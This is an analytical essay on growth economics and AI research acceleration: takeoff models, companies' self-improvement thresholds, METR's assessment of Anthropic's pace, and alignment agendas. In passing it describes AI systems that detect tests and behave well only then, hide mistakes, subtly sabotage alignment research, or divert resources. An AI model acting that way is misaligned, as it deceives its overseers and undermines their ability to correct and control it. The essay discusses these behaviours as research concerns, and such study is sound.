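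MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that institutions will not speed up as much as technology. Governments would face decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted coups, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds within a few years of one another. Later AI systems could help with many of these problems, so they ask which ones need work before that help arrives. Preventing a small group from seizing power is one, since the group could succeed before good AI advice is available. This early work is worth less if trustworthy AI advisers arrive well before the dangerous technologies, because most of it could then have waited.

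### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* took the idea of an intelligence explosion to an audience far beyond AI safety. He estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, with half an order of magnitude coming from larger training runs and another half from better algorithms. He added gains from turning chatbots into agents, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027.

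Aschenbrenner thought companies could then run perhaps a hundred million automated researchers, who might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. He cited Davidson's modelling and Epoch AI's estimates of research returns in support, but did not solve a growth model in the essay.

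Aschenbrenner replied to the objection that ideas get harder to find by saying that research effort would rise about a millionfold, and that it would be a strange coincidence if diminishing returns cancelled out exactly that much. This is an argument against expecting progress to continue at its old pace, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating, because a huge one-off increase in research labour produces only a temporary burst of progress if r is below 1. Aschenbrenner also accepted that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold the automated researchers back, so he expected progress to be about ten times as fast, not a million times.

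### What the companies' thresholds measure

Four months later Anthropic adopted a similar unit, years of progress per year, and took its numbers from Epoch AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do, required stronger security once AI could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this as the effective training compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

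| Source of progress | Growth per year | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.2-fold | Epoch AI |
| More efficient algorithms | 2.8-fold | Epoch AI |
| Improvements after training | 3-fold | Informal estimate |
| All three multiplied | About 35-fold | |

In Anthropic's calculation, effective compute had grown 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Effective compute is also the central quantity in Davidson's takeoff model, but Anthropic's calculation extrapolates a trend and has no terms for research effort or diminishing returns.

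Anthropic has since reworded the threshold several times. In February 2026 it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes the two because "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Growth economists make the same point with a λ below 1.

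Under the July version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares that rate with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research, and with the pace it would expect without AI's help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic also crosses the threshold if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five.

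The policy comes closest to growth theory in its requirement of further acceleration. Anthropic wanted to exclude a case in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. It says it aims to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and concedes that this has been hard to turn into a test.

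A doubling alone would not be enough to detect a software intelligence explosion, as the formulas for steady growth show. Suppose that chips and human researchers both grow at the rate c. Effective compute, the product of chips and software efficiency, then grows at

c · (1 + r) with human researchers

c/(1 − r) with fully automated research

The second rate is 1/(1 − r²) times the first. At r = 0.7, the rate of progress nearly doubles permanently, but progress never becomes self-sustaining because r is below 1. A company in this position would see its rate of progress rise and then level off, and during the rise it would have to judge whether further acceleration would follow.

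OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for accelerated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical levels for each kind of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. For AI self-improvement, the April 2025 version sets the Critical level at either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models produced "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", with that pace sustained for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and another for AI that could replace any of the company's AI research teams at comparable cost.

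| Company | Unit | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Progress in overall capabilities per year | Twice as fast | Fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and expected pace without AI |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Time per model generation | One fifth | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Pace of AI progress | For example, twice as fast | 2020 to 2024 |

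OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. This unit resembles Ord's generation time, the length of a round of improvement, though OpenAI chose it before he published his analysis. It is also hard to apply. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation, explained how to compare generations, or specified how long "several months" is. The post proposes stopping development when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months. That limit would be easier to check, but time horizons measure a model's abilities, not the speed of research, so a company could reach it through bigger training runs alone.

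The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports. It commits to delaying development only in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of all competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It says that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development. The threshold therefore serves mainly as a warning, and a false alarm disrupts development less than it would under a policy that required a halt.

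*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an economic paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes the equation missing from these policies. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, to calculate what AI could do to output and jobs by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even then, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity, because physical tasks still limit research and a one-off increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas only slowly.

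Korinek and colleagues say the research effect is probably a lower bound, because they leave out feedback between research and automation that could make growth explosive. They also leave out catastrophic risks. So Anthropic has used growth economics to study employment, while its safety policy uses a doubled trend to address self-improving AI.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had in fact doubled. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the news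 site Bot Mutiny.

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

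Much of the acceleration was visible only inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that released models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump, at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. However, METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

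A benchmark index also has no natural unit. A doubled slope on AECI means doubled growth in effective compute only if the score rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. Anthropic's policy illustrates its threshold with effective compute (81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold), so applying METR's result to that example requires this assumption. METR also noted that Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks.

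METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. But it thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the whole acceleration. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index became twice as fast in 2024, when the company began to train models to reason at length before they answer. Nobody attributed that jump to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024 but did so by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may simply have had the same breakthrough a year later.

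A late breakthrough in training should leave Anthropic's progress at a new steady pace, as it did OpenAI's, while growing help from AI should keep speeding it up. One year of noisy scores is too little to show which of the two explanations is right. METR had other evidence for its view, but Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

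The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. This is about as close as the public version comes to a statement about β. Readers can't verify this, but METR disclosed several facts that help them judge how far to trust its assessment: it took no payment, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

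### Anthropic's decision on its threshold

The published figure of 1.9 does not by itself show whether Anthropic had doubled its pace, because the interval extends well above and below 2. The baseline is also debatable. AI tools were already helping programmers in 2025, so METR's comparison period may include some acceleration by AI, which would make the true ratio higher than 1.9. If progress in that period was unusually slow for other reasons, 1.9 is too high.

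Anthropic's position changed within three months. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

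In early November, Anthropic wrote in the securities filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. The decision therefore rests partly on a forecast whose basis Anthropic has not published.

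### From a doubled pace to a growth model

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, then used a growth model to work out how much help each researcher must be getting from AI. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

| Quantity | Speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times |
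| Research labour at first | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour after months of faster progress | About 10 times |

Software progress has to speed up more than overall progress because growth in training compute has not sped up. If software and compute each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, and compute still does, doubling the total to four requires three units from software. Cotra widened this threefold software speed-up to a range of two to three because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration. She assumed that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of software progress proportional to the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by the square of the software speed-up. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, and the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new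 pace.

Her result of about 10 is near the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But it depends heavily on the weight given to labour, which makes the agreement less impressive. With the one-third share that Ho and Whitfill estimated, labour would have to rise by the cube of the software speed-up, or 8- to 27-fold, even before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. If experiments limited research as strictly as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies, no amount of labour could have doubled progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a strict limit, provided that AI caused the faster progress and that Anthropic had not greatly increased its computing power for experiments.

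Kwa (2026), also at METR, had tried a similar inference in July from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced per day, which was eight times what it had been between 2021 and 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. This assumes that each line of code is as valuable as before and that the code is no more verbose, and others at METR disagreed with him.

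### Automation at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The 26 percent can't simply be used as the share of automated tasks in Aghion and colleagues' model of research, although the two look similar. At an elasticity of 0.5, fully automating 26 percent of tasks would raise research output at most 1/0.74², or 1.8-fold. The tenfold increase in research labour that Cotra inferred would require automating about 68 percent. The 26 percent and the tenfold increase can both be right only if AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, and Anthropic's measure does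 not show by how much.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, as Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, beat the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In late November, however, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

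AI writes most of the code at both companies, yet only Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research. The two results may also differ because each company uses its own index, or because Anthropic has automated more of the work around the code.

None of these measurements estimates a parameter of a growth model. METR and Google DeepMind measured how fast capabilities improve, and Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of work. Estimating r would also require the growth rates of software efficiency and of the research effort behind it, including AI's contribution. METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers, AI use and figures on algorithmic progress, which may be most of what such an estimate requires, but the algorithmic figures are redacted. Tadepalli complains that researchers have no agreed measure of automated research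 and that each developer reports different statistics.

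## What technical alignment research has taken from growth economics

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed plans for technical alignment research, contains a growth equation, which AI companies' safety policies do not. The paper sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes a runaway feedback loop in AI research as plausible "based on research on economic growth models". The paper uses growth economics mainly as a reason to prepare for very fast progress, and growth economics has little influence on its alignment methods.

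### An assumption based on growth models

Shah and colleagues base their plan on five assumptions about AI development.

| Assumption | Main evidence | What follows for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep using today's general approach | Past gains from computing power, data and better algorithms | Methods should suit systems built on learning and search |
| AI can surpass the best humans | Chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins | AI has to help people supervise AI |
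| AGI could arrive by 2030, or much later | Published forecasts, including Davidson's takeoff model | Methods should be usable at short notice |
| Progress could accelerate sharply | Growth models, estimates of r and surveys | AI has to speed up safety research too |
| Capabilities rise smoothly as inputs rise | Past technologies and benchmark results | Researchers can test methods on current systems and leave some risks for later |

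For the fourth assumption, they cite economists on both sides. The sceptics include Acemoglu and Nordhaus, who put world growth of 20 percent a year at least a century away. In a 2018 survey, economists' median forecast for world growth between 2010 and 2100 was 2 percent a year. The other side includes most of the works that AI strategy groups rely on, such as Hanson's models, Trammell and Korinek's survey, GATE, MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds for explosive growth.

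Shah and colleagues then write out Jones's equation, let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and show that an explosion requires r to exceed 1. Their evidence on r comes from the 2024 study for Epoch AI, in which computer chess was the only field with a central estimate below 1. That estimate is only 1.1 standard errors below 1, so it does not clearly rule out an explosion. The estimates for the other fields are not statistically significantly above 1. Shah and colleagues point out that the equation is too optimistic because it leaves out experiments, and too cautious because it holds the number of chips fixed.

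In surveys, AI researchers gave a median probability of 20 percent to explosive growth two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

They conclude from this only that an acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for. They argue that developers have to prepare before the evidence is clear, because severe harm leaves no chance to learn from the first accident. Most of the dispute about r therefore has little effect on the plan. An r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 lead to very different forecasts, but the estimates are so uncertain that either would leave acceleration plausible. METR has since found faster progress at Anthropic, which supports the assumption more directly, although Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own as late as October 2026.

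### What acceleration changes in the plan

Faster progress leaves less calendar time to notice and fix new problems. If AI research ran ten times as fast, researchers would have about five weeks to solve a problem they now have a year to solve. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI will also have to do much of the safety research.

They expect this to work at first, because AI is likely to speed up tasks that safety and capabilities research share, such as programming experiments and creating datasets. In the longer term, they find it hard to predict which kind of research will benefit more. Suppose that, at today's pace, a safety problem takes four years to solve and the AI systems that make it urgent are five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the solution takes 4.8 months and the systems take six, so the solution arrives in time. If safety research becomes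 only five times as fast while capabilities research still becomes ten times as fast, the solution takes 9.6 months and arrives too late.

Researchers could study this problem using a growth model with separate equations for safety and capabilities research. Davidson and colleagues already use separate equations for software and hardware. Shah and colleagues suggest investing more in AI for safety research if that research falls behind, but leave the details for later because they depend on what future AI systems are good at.

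Shah and colleagues also want methods that developers can apply at short notice, so their plan concentrates on changes to existing training and deployment and leaves out foundational research that might take many years. Acceleration is one reason for this choice, but the possibility of AGI by 2030 would be enough to justify it. People will also need AI's help to supervise systems more capable than themselves, however slowly those systems arrive. If Shah and colleagues became convinced that r was far below 1, they would lose one argument for urgency, but most of the plan would stay the same.

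The fifth assumption is meant to reconcile acceleration with cautious testing. It is that AI capabilities do not jump when computing power, data and research effort increase gradually, but it puts no limit on how fast these inputs can grow. Suppose that every doubling of research effort adds five points to a benchmark score. If effort doubles once a year, the score rises by five points a year. If automation makes effort double every month, the score rises by 60 points a year. The second case looks like a jump when plotted against time, but developers who test their systems after every doubling would see the same five-point increases in both cases. In the second case, they would have to finish each round of tests in a month instead of a year, which again requires AI's help.

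Their evidence for smooth progress comes mostly from the history of technology and from benchmarks, but they also argue from how the parts of a research problem combine. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so a single breakthrough changes it only a little. Economists describe this distinction with the elasticity of substitution, but the argument doesn't require a growth model.

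Shah and colleagues assume smooth progress, so they postpone work on some risks, including most of those specific to superintelligence. They expect to see these risks coming as long as safety research speeds up along with everything else. Waiting therefore depends on the same unanswered question about which kind of research AI will help more.

### Do the alignment methods depend on a growth model?

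The first part of the plan is to train AI systems that pursue the intended goals. A central method is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might each point out flaws in the other's answers to a human judge. Developers then train the model on a wider range of situations, especially those where it fails. The second part limits the damage if this training does not work, for instance by monitoring the AI and restricting its access to other systems.

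Shah and colleagues explain these methods without using a growth rate, an elasticity or a value of r. Amplified oversight depends on whether a model can find and explain a flaw that another model has hidden. This task is equally hard whether software efficiency doubles every month or every ten years, though slower progress would give researchers more time to improve the method.

The plan's discussion of what it calls bootstrapping is where acceleration comes closest to affecting the choice of methods. If AI systems eventually replace human researchers, each generation will have to align the next. Shah and colleagues argue that only an aligned system would try its best to do this. Safeguards might stop a misaligned system from causing severe harm directly, but they would not make it do good alignment research, and people might fail to notice subtle sabotage. The prospect of automated research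 is therefore a reason to invest in alignment and not just in safeguards. But the argument requires only that AI take over the research, so it would hold even if r were 0.5 and automation sped up progress without making it self-sustaining.

### Takeoff speed as a reason for choosing research

Beliefs about takeoff can also influence which problems researchers work on, even if their papers contain no growth models. In the slow takeoff that Christiano expected, AI would already be transforming the economy before it became superintelligent. His dispute with people who expected a fast takeoff was mainly about this earlier period, not about what superintelligence could do.

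In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, applied this dispute to the choice of research projects. He argued that in a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worried about it would have to do most of the alignment research. He thought they should then choose technical problems and try to solve them. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the same problems first, and companies would work on them for their own reasons. In that case, he thought people worried about catastrophe should predict what those companies would neglect and work on that.

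This changed how Shlegeris saw several well-known methods, including debate between AI systems and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and then train the system on them. He had come to expect that companies would use simple versions of these methods anyway. Researchers who studied them early were mainly finding out how much the methods could achieve.

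Several readers replied to the post that a slow takeoff would help less than Shlegeris expected. One argued that by fixing the problems their customers can see, companies train systems to hide the rest, so the danger might never become obvious even in a gradual takeoff. Shlegeris answered that the public would notice slight misalignment in systems it used every day, and that small disasters would make the danger clearer. Another reader argued that some research takes years no matter how many people join later. If takeoff lasts N years and the safety research takes N + 1, research that starts when takeoff begins will finish too late. Good ideas also take time to spread. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, for example.

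Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both Shlegeris and the reader who worried about hidden problems. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on improving models' behaviour through further training. This fits the prediction that companies would adopt simple alignment methods on their own. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes the test results less trustworthy. Some problems may therefore be getting harder to see as AI becomes more widely used.

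Someone who thinks a slow takeoff is likely may still have reason to prepare for a fast one, because less safety work would be done before it. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 30 percent and would leave time for 1,000 researcher-years of safety work, while a slow one would allow 10,000. If each doubling of total work helps equally, the value of one more researcher-year is proportional to the probability of that takeoff divided by the total work done before it. That is 0.3/1,000 for the fast takeoff and 0.7/10,000 for the slow one, so an extra year spent preparing for the fast takeoff is worth over four times as much. This advantage shrinks if alignment in a fast takeoff is so difficult that extra work would hardly help. Takeoff models can supply the probabilities but not the difficulty of alignment.

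Shlegeris later commented that his point still explained many disagreements about AI safety. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, took a similar view of gradual progress in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah expects to see problems coming and thinks researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems by trial and error. He accepts some risk that methods will stop working when AI first becomes powerful enough to take over. Wiblin questioned whether success with current systems is strong evidence about superhuman ones. A growth model cannot answer that question because it addresses how soon AI reaches new abilities, not how AI behaves when it reaches them.

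### The economics in other agendas

Four other documents from 2025 and 2026 help show whether Google DeepMind's use of growth economics is unusual. They are too few to measure how often alignment researchers draw on it, and they range in purpose from recommending projects to surveying a year's work.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts from the premise that AI will have radically transformed the world by the time the research matters most. Anthropic does not use growth economics to support this premise. It comes closest to forecasters' concerns when it asks for benchmarks on which AI systems will not quickly reach the maximum score, so that experts can extrapolate AI progress. It recommends game theory for insights into groups of interacting AI systems.

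One of Anthropic's research directions, recursive oversight, nevertheless resembles a growth problem. Researchers use an imperfect method of scoring an AI's answers to train AI assistants, then use those assistants to build a better scoring method, and can then repeat the process. To remain useful, the scoring has to improve at least as quickly as the models being scored. Anthropic describes this as a problem of correcting errors and does not model the two rates of improvement.

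The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has gone further in asking economists for help. Its Alignment Project is a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems safe. *Our priority research areas* covers how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to prevent those actions if systems attempt them. It groups the detailed questions by academic discipline, and in August 2025 the institute posted those for economists as *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

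The project's website has the same list under *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. It covers what a strategic AI would choose to reveal, how to design incentives when an AI's possible actions are unknown, how limited reasoning affects behaviour, and whether AI systems might collude. Growth theory is not on the list, although the institute also accepts proposals on unlisted questions.

A result about contracts illustrates the kind of economics UK AISI wants. Suppose a contractor gets 20 percent of what a project earns, and the client knows of one method that would earn the contractor a profit of 10. The contractor may know other methods, but will switch only to one that is at least as profitable. The project must therefore earn at least 50 on average, so the client keeps at least 40, even without knowing what the other methods are. This guarantee fails if the contractor can also do the client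 severe harm without sharing the loss. UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best for an AI whose possible actions include sabotage.

The list does include discounting, which in GATE determines how much the planner invests. UK AISI asks what happens if developers train an AI to care little about the future. If the AI halves the value of a reward for every step it has to wait, a reward of 100 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.1 to it. The AI then has little reason to gather power for the sake of later rewards, but it may also be less useful for long projects.

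The broadest of the four documents is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which organises about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into research agendas. None of the agendas is about takeoff or economic growth. This is weak evidence, because the review deliberately leaves out strategy and would exclude work like Davidson's even if alignment researchers used it regularly. The agendas closest to the subject are more informative. One concerns AI systems that supervise the improvement of other AI systems, which the review describes in terms of tracking changes in behaviour and testing self-modification. Another, on aligning several AI systems at once, draws on game theory.

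Lack of contact cannot fully explain why growth economics is missing. Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the growth and takeoff reports, also funded the review under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Ege Erdil and Fin Moorhouse, who have both written about explosive growth, helped with it. Some of the review's details are unreliable. Each entry received only about two hours of work, and one reader found three invented titles. Those errors affect individual papers more than the overall list of agendas.

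By 2026, the acceleration of AI research had become a subject of technical safety research. Casper and Mindermann wrote up priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including finding out how plausible and how close an unmanageable intelligence explosion is, and defining warning signs for it. They put these two priorities in a chapter on societal resilience, which also covers monitoring activity inside AI companies. They discuss methods for overseeing highly capable AI in a different chapter, where they warn that such methods could also help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor, so that safety research might contribute to the acceleration.

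One measurement Casper and Mindermann want is capital's share of research spending, a standard quantity in growth economics. A laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75 percent. The share should rise as AI systems take over work from employees, but it would also rise if experiments became more expensive, as Whitfill and Wu found they had at leading laboratories. To measure automation, a company would have to separate the cost of running AI systems that do research from the cost of the experiments.

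Casper and Mindermann also want to know whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities research, and they say that even basic measures of this kind do not exist yet. Shah and colleagues had left the same question open a year earlier, and their plan to postpone work on superintelligence depends on the answer.

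## Explanations for the limited effect on alignment research

The research agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and UK AISI do not explain why growth economics has so little influence on their methods, so any explanation has to be inferred from what the growth models contain, what data exist and who works with whom. The models may leave out what alignment researchers study, or alignment progress may be too hard to measure for anyone to model it well. Growth economists and alignment researchers may also have too little contact, or alignment researchers may not need growth forecasts for most of their work.

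### Risk and capability as single numbers

*The A.I. Dilemma* represents everything that could go wrong with an AI as a single yearly probability of extinction. Suppose one AI is dangerous because its developers rewarded answers that only looked right, and another because it behaves well only when it detects a test. The first problem calls for better ways to judge answers, and the second for ways to inspect what happens inside the model. If each AI carries a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, Jones's formula gives the same answer for both.

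In his paper on safety spending, Jones deliberately simplifies the risk from AI. He describes two different dangers, a person who uses AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox and a superintelligent AI that people cannot control, but represents both with one probability. He notes that the framework would work just as well for asteroids or climate change. That generality suits a question about national budgets, but the model cannot help anyone choose between alignment methods, because Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk at a given rate whatever the money pays for.

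*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Alignment researchers study when a system becomes misaligned, what it then does and how to prevent misalignment, so the models assume answers to much of what these researchers are trying to find out.

Other branches of economics do represent misalignment. Principal-agent theory studies what happens when someone delegates work to an agent with different goals, and several papers have described misaligned AI in these terms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) draws on the economics of organisations to model diversion, in which an AI uses resources for ends other than its operator's, and examines the effects on investment. Some of its parameter values are language models' estimates, an approach it presents as exploratory.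 UK AISI's questions for economists are also about incentives, contracts and collusion. Alignment researchers seem interested in economics when it deals with an AI's choices, which supports the view that growth models in particular leave out too much.

Growth models simplify capability. For example, Ord's model of a labour explosion adds AI workers without making them more able. He considers the lack of a model of an intelligence explosion an important gap in the literature.

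The gap is hard to fill because researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Ord points out that most benchmarks count the tasks a system can do, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new ones. Even if researchers agreed which of two systems was more intelligent, they would have no natural scale for how much more. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured in odds.

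A further problem for alignment researchers is that a measure of capability does not show what an AI does with its abilities. Two models can cost the same to run and get the same benchmark scores while only one of them hides its mistakes. Tadepalli's split between capability and efficiency shows that growth models can become more detailed, but both of his quantities still measure how much research AI can do. The policy advice he draws from them is for governments and does not help a researcher make a model honest. At his central estimates, regulators could rule out a software intelligence explosion by lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 percent.

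The papers clearly make these simplifications, but it is an inference that the simplifications put alignment researchers off. They can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues accepted the same simplifications when they used Jones's equation to argue that developers should prepare for an acceleration.

### No agreed measure of alignment progress

Forecasters calculate r for software, but doing the same for alignment research would require a growth rate of alignment, and researchers have no agreed unit for it. The failure rate on a safety test is an obvious candidate, but it can fall without the model becoming safer. If a model misbehaves in 4 percent of test scenarios and its successor in 1 percent, the successor may be four times as safe, or it may be no safer but recognise three quarters of the tests and behave well in those.

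An equation for safety research is easy to write down, as this illustration shows. The numbers are not estimates.

dS/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, A is the efficiency of AI software, and C is the fixed stock of chips that run AI systems for safety research. The parameters λ and β now describe safety research instead of software research. If A grows at the rate g, the steady growth rate of S is λg/β, by the same algebra as for Jones's equation. With λ = 1, β = 2 and software efficiency doubling every year, safety knowledge doubles every two years. After ten years, software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, and the stock of safety knowledge is 32 times as large.

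The two growth rates alone do not show that safety is falling behind, because they depend on how S and A are measured. If another researcher measured the same knowledge by the square of S, it would double every year, in step with software efficiency, and the estimate of β would fall from 2 to 1, even though the research itself had not changed. A different measure of A would also change the comparison. The growth rates can show whether safety is keeping up only if both quantities are tied to something that matters in itself, such as the chance that an AI of a given ability causes a catastrophe.

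Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, ties them together in this way. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. He measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives. The monthly hazard of people permanently losing control of AI is

hazard = (h + k · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

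F measures capability, from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. h is the danger of operating a model for a month, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Both change with F. Adding 0.69 to safety knowledge, S, halves the hazard at a given capability and pace. Slower development means people spend longer with each model, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow.

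The equation specifies the units, but Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. He therefore works backwards from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which an 18-month takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and strict limits on each company's risk reduce that chance to 40 percent. Gan represents those limits as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues.

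| Step in Gan's calculation | Total hazard |
|---|---|
| 75 percent chance of catastrophe without a pause | 1.39 |
| 40 percent chance with a pause | 0.51 |
| Hazard during the pause itself | 0.02 |
| Hazard left for the takeoff after the pause | 0.49 |

A year of safety research therefore has to reduce later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, or by 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month. This figure follows from two judgements about the probability of catastrophe and from Gan's choice to treat risk limits as a pause. It is not evidence about actual safety research, and Gan does not present it as such.

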